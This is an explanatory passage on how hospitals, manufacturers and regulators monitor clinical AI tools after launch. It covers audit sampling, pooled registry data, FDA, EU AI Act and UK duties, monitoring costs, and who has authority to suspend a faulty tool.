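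Closer sampling is more suitable when the report is plausible but vague, or when clinicians can catch the error themselves. The Royal College says that signals such as a rising disagreement rate, like the jump from 3% to 8%, or falling sensitivity may trigger closer monitoring, additional sampling or suspension pending review. It leaves local governance meetings to set the thresholds in proportion to clinical risk.

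The sample should come from the kind of case that the report concerns. If an intensive-care doctor says that the detector misses pneumothoraces on portable films, an expert could review the next 60 portable films that show a pneumothorax. If the fault makes the detector miss at least 5% of them, the review has at least a 95% chance of finding one or more misses. But every detector misses some cases, so the hospital must compare the number of misses with the usual rate. It must also decide before the review how many misses would lead it to suspend the tool for portable films. Otherwise people will tend to read an ambiguous result as support for what they already believed.

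Within a day or so, the hospital should tell the person who reported the problem that the records have been saved and whether the tool is still running. After the review, she should get the findings, the corrective action, who is responsible for it and when it is due. If investigators couldn't reproduce the error, they should tell her they couldn't confirm it and explain what was missing. "No fault found" would suggest that she was wrong, and she might not report the next error. The nurse in the example would learn that the software sent the alert, her screen hid it, and nobody could determine whether seeing it would have changed the outcome.

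## Who should monitor: hospital, manufacturer or central body?

Hospitals, manufacturers and central bodies such as regulators and registries each have a good claim to do the monitoring, because each can see faults that the others can't. Because the hospital controlled the ward computers, investigators found the alert that the nurse's screen had hidden. If the model had been at fault, only the vendor could have repaired it. Other hospitals with the same small screens would not have learned about the problem unless somebody told them.

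### The case for the hospital

A hospital knows what happened to the patient. The maker of a deterioration score may know that its software put the risk at 27%, but the hospital has the record of the patient's transfer to intensive care that afternoon. The hospital also knows whether it has bought a new scanner, or whether the night nurses have stopped reading the alerts.

This local knowledge matters because mistakes in using a tool can do more harm than faults in its software. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026), a legal analysis of US oversight, cites a study of reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices. Most reports concerned technical problems, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to have harmed a patient. That ratio may be too high, because manufacturers must report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while harmless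 misuse can easily go unreported.

A hospital can also act at once. The University of Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts itself, whatever Epic did about the model.

### The case for the manufacturer

The manufacturer has the model, its earlier versions and the original test data. It can compare a new version with the old one before any hospital installs it. Such a comparison could have revealed that two versions of the lung-nodule tool measured nodules differently. The manufacturer can also send one fix to every customer.

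The manufacturer also usually decides when the model changes. In the US, it can ask the FDA to accept a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In an example that Price takes from FDA guidance, the maker of a skin-lesion tool could use such a plan to make the tool work with new smartphone cameras, but not to sell a version for patients to use themselves. A company that can change a device this way is the obvious one to check the effects of those changes.

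*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues that manufacturers have strong reasons to cooperate, because a failure can bring lawsuits and damage their reputation. US law may protect a device maker that disclosed the risks to the doctor who chose the device, though Coleman and Pencina think this defence fails for complex AI that a doctor can't fully assess. But the threat of a lawsuit could discourage monitoring, since a company that looks for faults creates evidence that it knew about them.

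Manufacturers have so far studied accuracy much more than patients' outcomes. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Researchers could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and industry led 32 of those trials. Only three devices had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. The researchers may have missed some unregistered studies, but it would take a great many to change the conclusion.

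### Faults that only pooled data can reveal

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same pneumothorax detector, which normally finds 90% of cases. Each hospital has 40 cases a year, and experts confirm every one.

| Situation | Cases found at one hospital | Cases found at all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 36 of 40 (90%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) |
| An update lowers sensitivity to 85% everywhere | 34 of 40 (85%) | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
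| A new scanner lowers sensitivity to 50% at this hospital only | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1,784 of 2,000 (89%) |

The hospital can't detect the faulty update because its count often varies by two through chance, but the pooled shortfall of 100 cases is far too large to be chance. The scanner fault is obvious at the hospital but lowers the pooled figure by less than one percentage point. A central body therefore needs to look at each hospital's results as well as the total, and to allow for the few hospitals that will look abnormal by chance.

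Pooling also saves time. A hospital needs about 155 confirmed cases from before the change and another 155 from after it to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. One of these hospitals would take nearly four years to collect the later cases, while all 50 together would take about four weeks.

A central body can also be more independent than a manufacturer that tests its own product. In the Welsh glucose-meter case, police asked Abbott, the manufacturer, to do the testing.

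### Should monitoring cover only unpredictable, high-risk devices?

Coleman and Pencina would limit AI-specific surveillance to devices that are unpredictable and carry a medium or high risk of harm. They call a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for identical inputs, whether those inputs are entered in immediate succession or a long time apart. Other devices would stay under the general safety rules for medical devices.

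Coleman and Pencina propose periodic revalidation for devices that adapt to new data. Testers would rerun the manufacturer's original test cases, often at first and then less often if the results stayed stable. Hospitals could add their own cases but wouldn't have to label any. For devices whose programming makes their outputs vary, they propose performance monitoring, in which the electronic record would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline.

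Their best argument is cost. Expensive monitoring for every tool would favour wealthy hospitals, and patients gain nothing from extra checks on harmless variation. The FDA also lacks the resources to expand surveillance much by itself.

However, their definition leaves out many of the faults that hospitals have found. A fixed model can always give the same output for the same image and still fail when the images change. This seems to have happened to the mammography tool that began flagging nearly half of all studies, and to Mayo's artery-outlining tool. Rerunning the original test cases would probably have found nothing wrong with either. The proposed category for adaptive devices may also cover almost no devices, since Price writes that the FDA has not yet authorised any AI that changes its own parameters.

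Limiting surveillance according to risk is easier to defend. A hospital could rank its tools by how badly an error would hurt a patient, how often the inputs or the model change, and how likely a clinician is to catch the error. A pneumothorax detector that runs on several types of scanner would then get regular audits even if it is perfectly predictable, and a scheduling tool might get only a check that it is running.

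### What hospitals manage now

The US survey that found predictive AI in 71% of hospitals in 2024 also asked how they check it. Healthcare Dive gives the share of users that did each kind of check at all, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* applies a stricter count:

| Check | Did any | Did it for all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
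| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

On the stricter count, accuracy checks rose from 63% in 2023 and bias checks from 45%. Oversight was worse in 2022, when about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). A hospital that checks "most" of its models may still leave out the riskiest ones.

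Responsibility is often divided even within a hospital. Three-quarters of hospitals held several entities accountable for evaluating predictive AI, according to a survey published by the US government's health-IT office (ASTP, 2025). This can bring in more expertise, but each group may assume that another is monitoring the AI.

Half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals. As more of these small hospitals adopt it, more of the monitoring will fall to hospitals with few specialists and too few cases to measure accuracy well.

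Generative tools make the gap harder to measure. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that result from a 2025 national survey. The questions about local evaluation described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered only predictive AI, so the answers can't show how many hospitals check their AI scribes and chat tools.

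TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations with third-party AI, 92% said they evaluated it, but 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated place to test it. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow was effective, and others used it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. Eleven of the 27 cited a lack of money, staff, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI plans.

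Large health systems have more staff but also far more AI tools. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, and its dedicated laboratory tests the higher-risk ones before launch and monitors them afterwards.

Both are trying a commercial platform to reduce the work. Inova, which helped to develop it, used to choose data connections and measures for each tool separately. It now starts from standard sets, which its chief AI officer, Jon McManus, estimates cover about 95% of what it needs. He said that adding tools to the monitoring system took roughly six to eight weeks. If each tool takes that long and 12 arrive every month, staff will be working on about 17 to 22 at any time.

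There are few published estimates of what monitoring costs. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney model and fit it into a hospital's workflow, but that doesn't include monitoring the model after launch. If an expert needs ten hours to check 300 cases, two such audits a year for each of 70 tools would take 1,400 hours, or most of a full-time job. Many tools wouldn't need such an audit, but checking a visit note against its recording takes much longer than the two minutes per case assumed here.

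*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The post doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen. Papers about a new model often cover only the period up to launch, and some of these hospitals may have arranged oversight without reporting it. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with formal oversight in up to about 22% of deployments.

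### What the law requires

Under the FDA's device-reporting regulation, as Price describes it, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Individual clinicians and patients have no legal duty to report anything. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports.

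These rules cover harmful events, not performance. Suppose the invented hospital's audit finds that the pneumothorax detector has a sensitivity of 77%, not the 96% staff had assumed. If nobody has linked a death or serious injury to the detector, the hospital probably has no duty to tell the FDA.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale, but Coleman and Pencina note that the agency considers this power limited. Recently, the FDA has largely held consultations on real-world performance. It requested comment in 2025, then published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after launch. TechTarget reports that comments on the paper are due by 19 October 2026.

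The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it professionally. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. The Act then requires automatic logging (Article 12) and monitoring after sale (Article 72). Khan and Saeed think a medical log should include model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, overrides and adverse events, but this list is their interpretation, and a provider might log less.

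A hospital is usually a deployer under the EU AI Act. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, summarises a deployer's duties under Article 26. The hospital must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate most ward alerts, but too short to study cancers that appear between screening rounds. It would also be too short for a case like the Welsh nurses' trial, which began about two years after the disputed glucose tests.

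Under Article 25, a hospital may become a provider if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, for example by turning a general chat model into a diagnostic tool. The hospital could then take on a manufacturer's duties for a model that another company can retrain without the hospital's permission.

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. Khan and Saeed add that the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The final list of duties may therefore be shorter. The EU's existing device regulation still governs surveillance after sale.

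In the UK, the manufacturer has the legal duty to carry out surveillance, while the departmental audits that the Royal College of Radiologists describes are a matter of professional guidance.

Many tools fall partly or wholly outside device law:

| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Detector that reads medical images | Inside device law |
| Sepsis or deterioration score | Varies; Cognizant says the Epic Sepsis Model had no FDA clearance because hospitals used it as decision-support software |
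| AI scribe that only drafts notes | Usually outside |
| Chat tool that advises on a particular patient | Can become a regulated device in the EU, even if the same model is unregulated as a device when used for administration |
| Scheduling or billing tool | Usually outside, unless it affects clinical care |

When device law doesn't cover a tool, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks it. Scribes and other documentation tools make up a large part of these tools, and 52% of the leaders in the 27 interviews said their organisations had deployed them.

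### Who pays for monitoring

Price argues that the US payment system discourages monitoring. Insurers rarely pay for the infrastructure it requires, and a hospital that shares its findings gets no particular benefit. Poorer hospitals can't afford the work, and richer ones have little incentive to do it.

One remedy he suggests is for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the largest US public insurance programmes, to pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they report how it performs and how staff use it. CMS already ties some payments to readmission rates. This approach could cover tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. But a hospital paid to use AI has a reason to report good results, so CMS would need independent audits of some of the figures. A reporting requirement without funding would be hardest on small hospitals.

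Epic rewards hospitals that contribute de-identified patient records to its Cosmos system with predictions based on similar patients elsewhere. Price sees a problem if only one company can learn from such data. Epic also sells its own models, so a hospital would still want an outside body to judge those models.

### Registries and ECRI's work with the FDA

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry includes cases where the AI and the radiologist's report agree, so it can estimate how often they disagree. ECRI's reporting network can't, because people send it only suspected errors.

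A newer ECRI project could help fill this gap. On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. These details come only from Schabacker's remarks, and he didn't give a timetable, the contract's value, the names of any hospitals or the data they would share.

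In the registry Coleman and Pencina propose, software at each hospital would turn patients' records into anonymous summaries and share them with other hospitals, the manufacturer and the FDA. This protects privacy, but nobody can settle a disputed case from a summary, so each hospital would have to keep the original records.

| Arrangement | Data it pools | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
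| Assess-AI | AI outputs and findings from reports | Its accuracy figures match blind rereadings of randomly chosen images |
| ECRI's reporting network | Accounts of suspected errors | Its warnings lead other hospitals to find and fix the same fault |
| ECRI's project with the FDA | Device performance over time; details not yet public | Hospitals that apply the method to the same data get the same answer, and small hospitals can afford it |
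| Coleman and Pencina's proposed registry | Anonymous summaries of errors, safety events and outcomes | It detects shared faults sooner than its members do |

A registry's staff could also test their monitoring method on a past fault. They could run it on old results from 50 breast-screening sites, including the one where a software upgrade tripled the AI's recall rate, without knowing which site that was. They would record how long the method took to raise an alarm about that site and how many false alarms it raised about the other 49. These results would be much better evidence of how well the registry detects faults than the number of hospitals that have joined.

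### Who can switch a tool off

Faster detection helps patients only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three kinds of authority: to override one result, to suspend the tool across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. A doctor can override a result alone, but at night she may not know who can suspend the tool.

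The American Medical Association's (AMA) October 2026 framework offers a principle for dividing these tasks. It covers agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out clinical tasks with some independence. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) explains that the framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a later AMA brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The framework isn't binding, but its principle also suits simpler tools.

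For example, if a pneumothorax detector starts missing cases after an update, the hospital should suspend it, because only the hospital can protect the next patient immediately. The manufacturer should find the cause, repair the model and warn its other customers. A regulator or safety organisation should check that the warning reached those customers. The hospital should then test the repaired version on its own images before turning it back on.

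A hospital has the most influence over the manufacturer before signing the contract. Khan and Saeed advise buyers of systems built on general-purpose models to make technical documentation a condition of supply. The contract could also require advance notice of every update, access to the full logs and prompt reports of faults at other hospitals.
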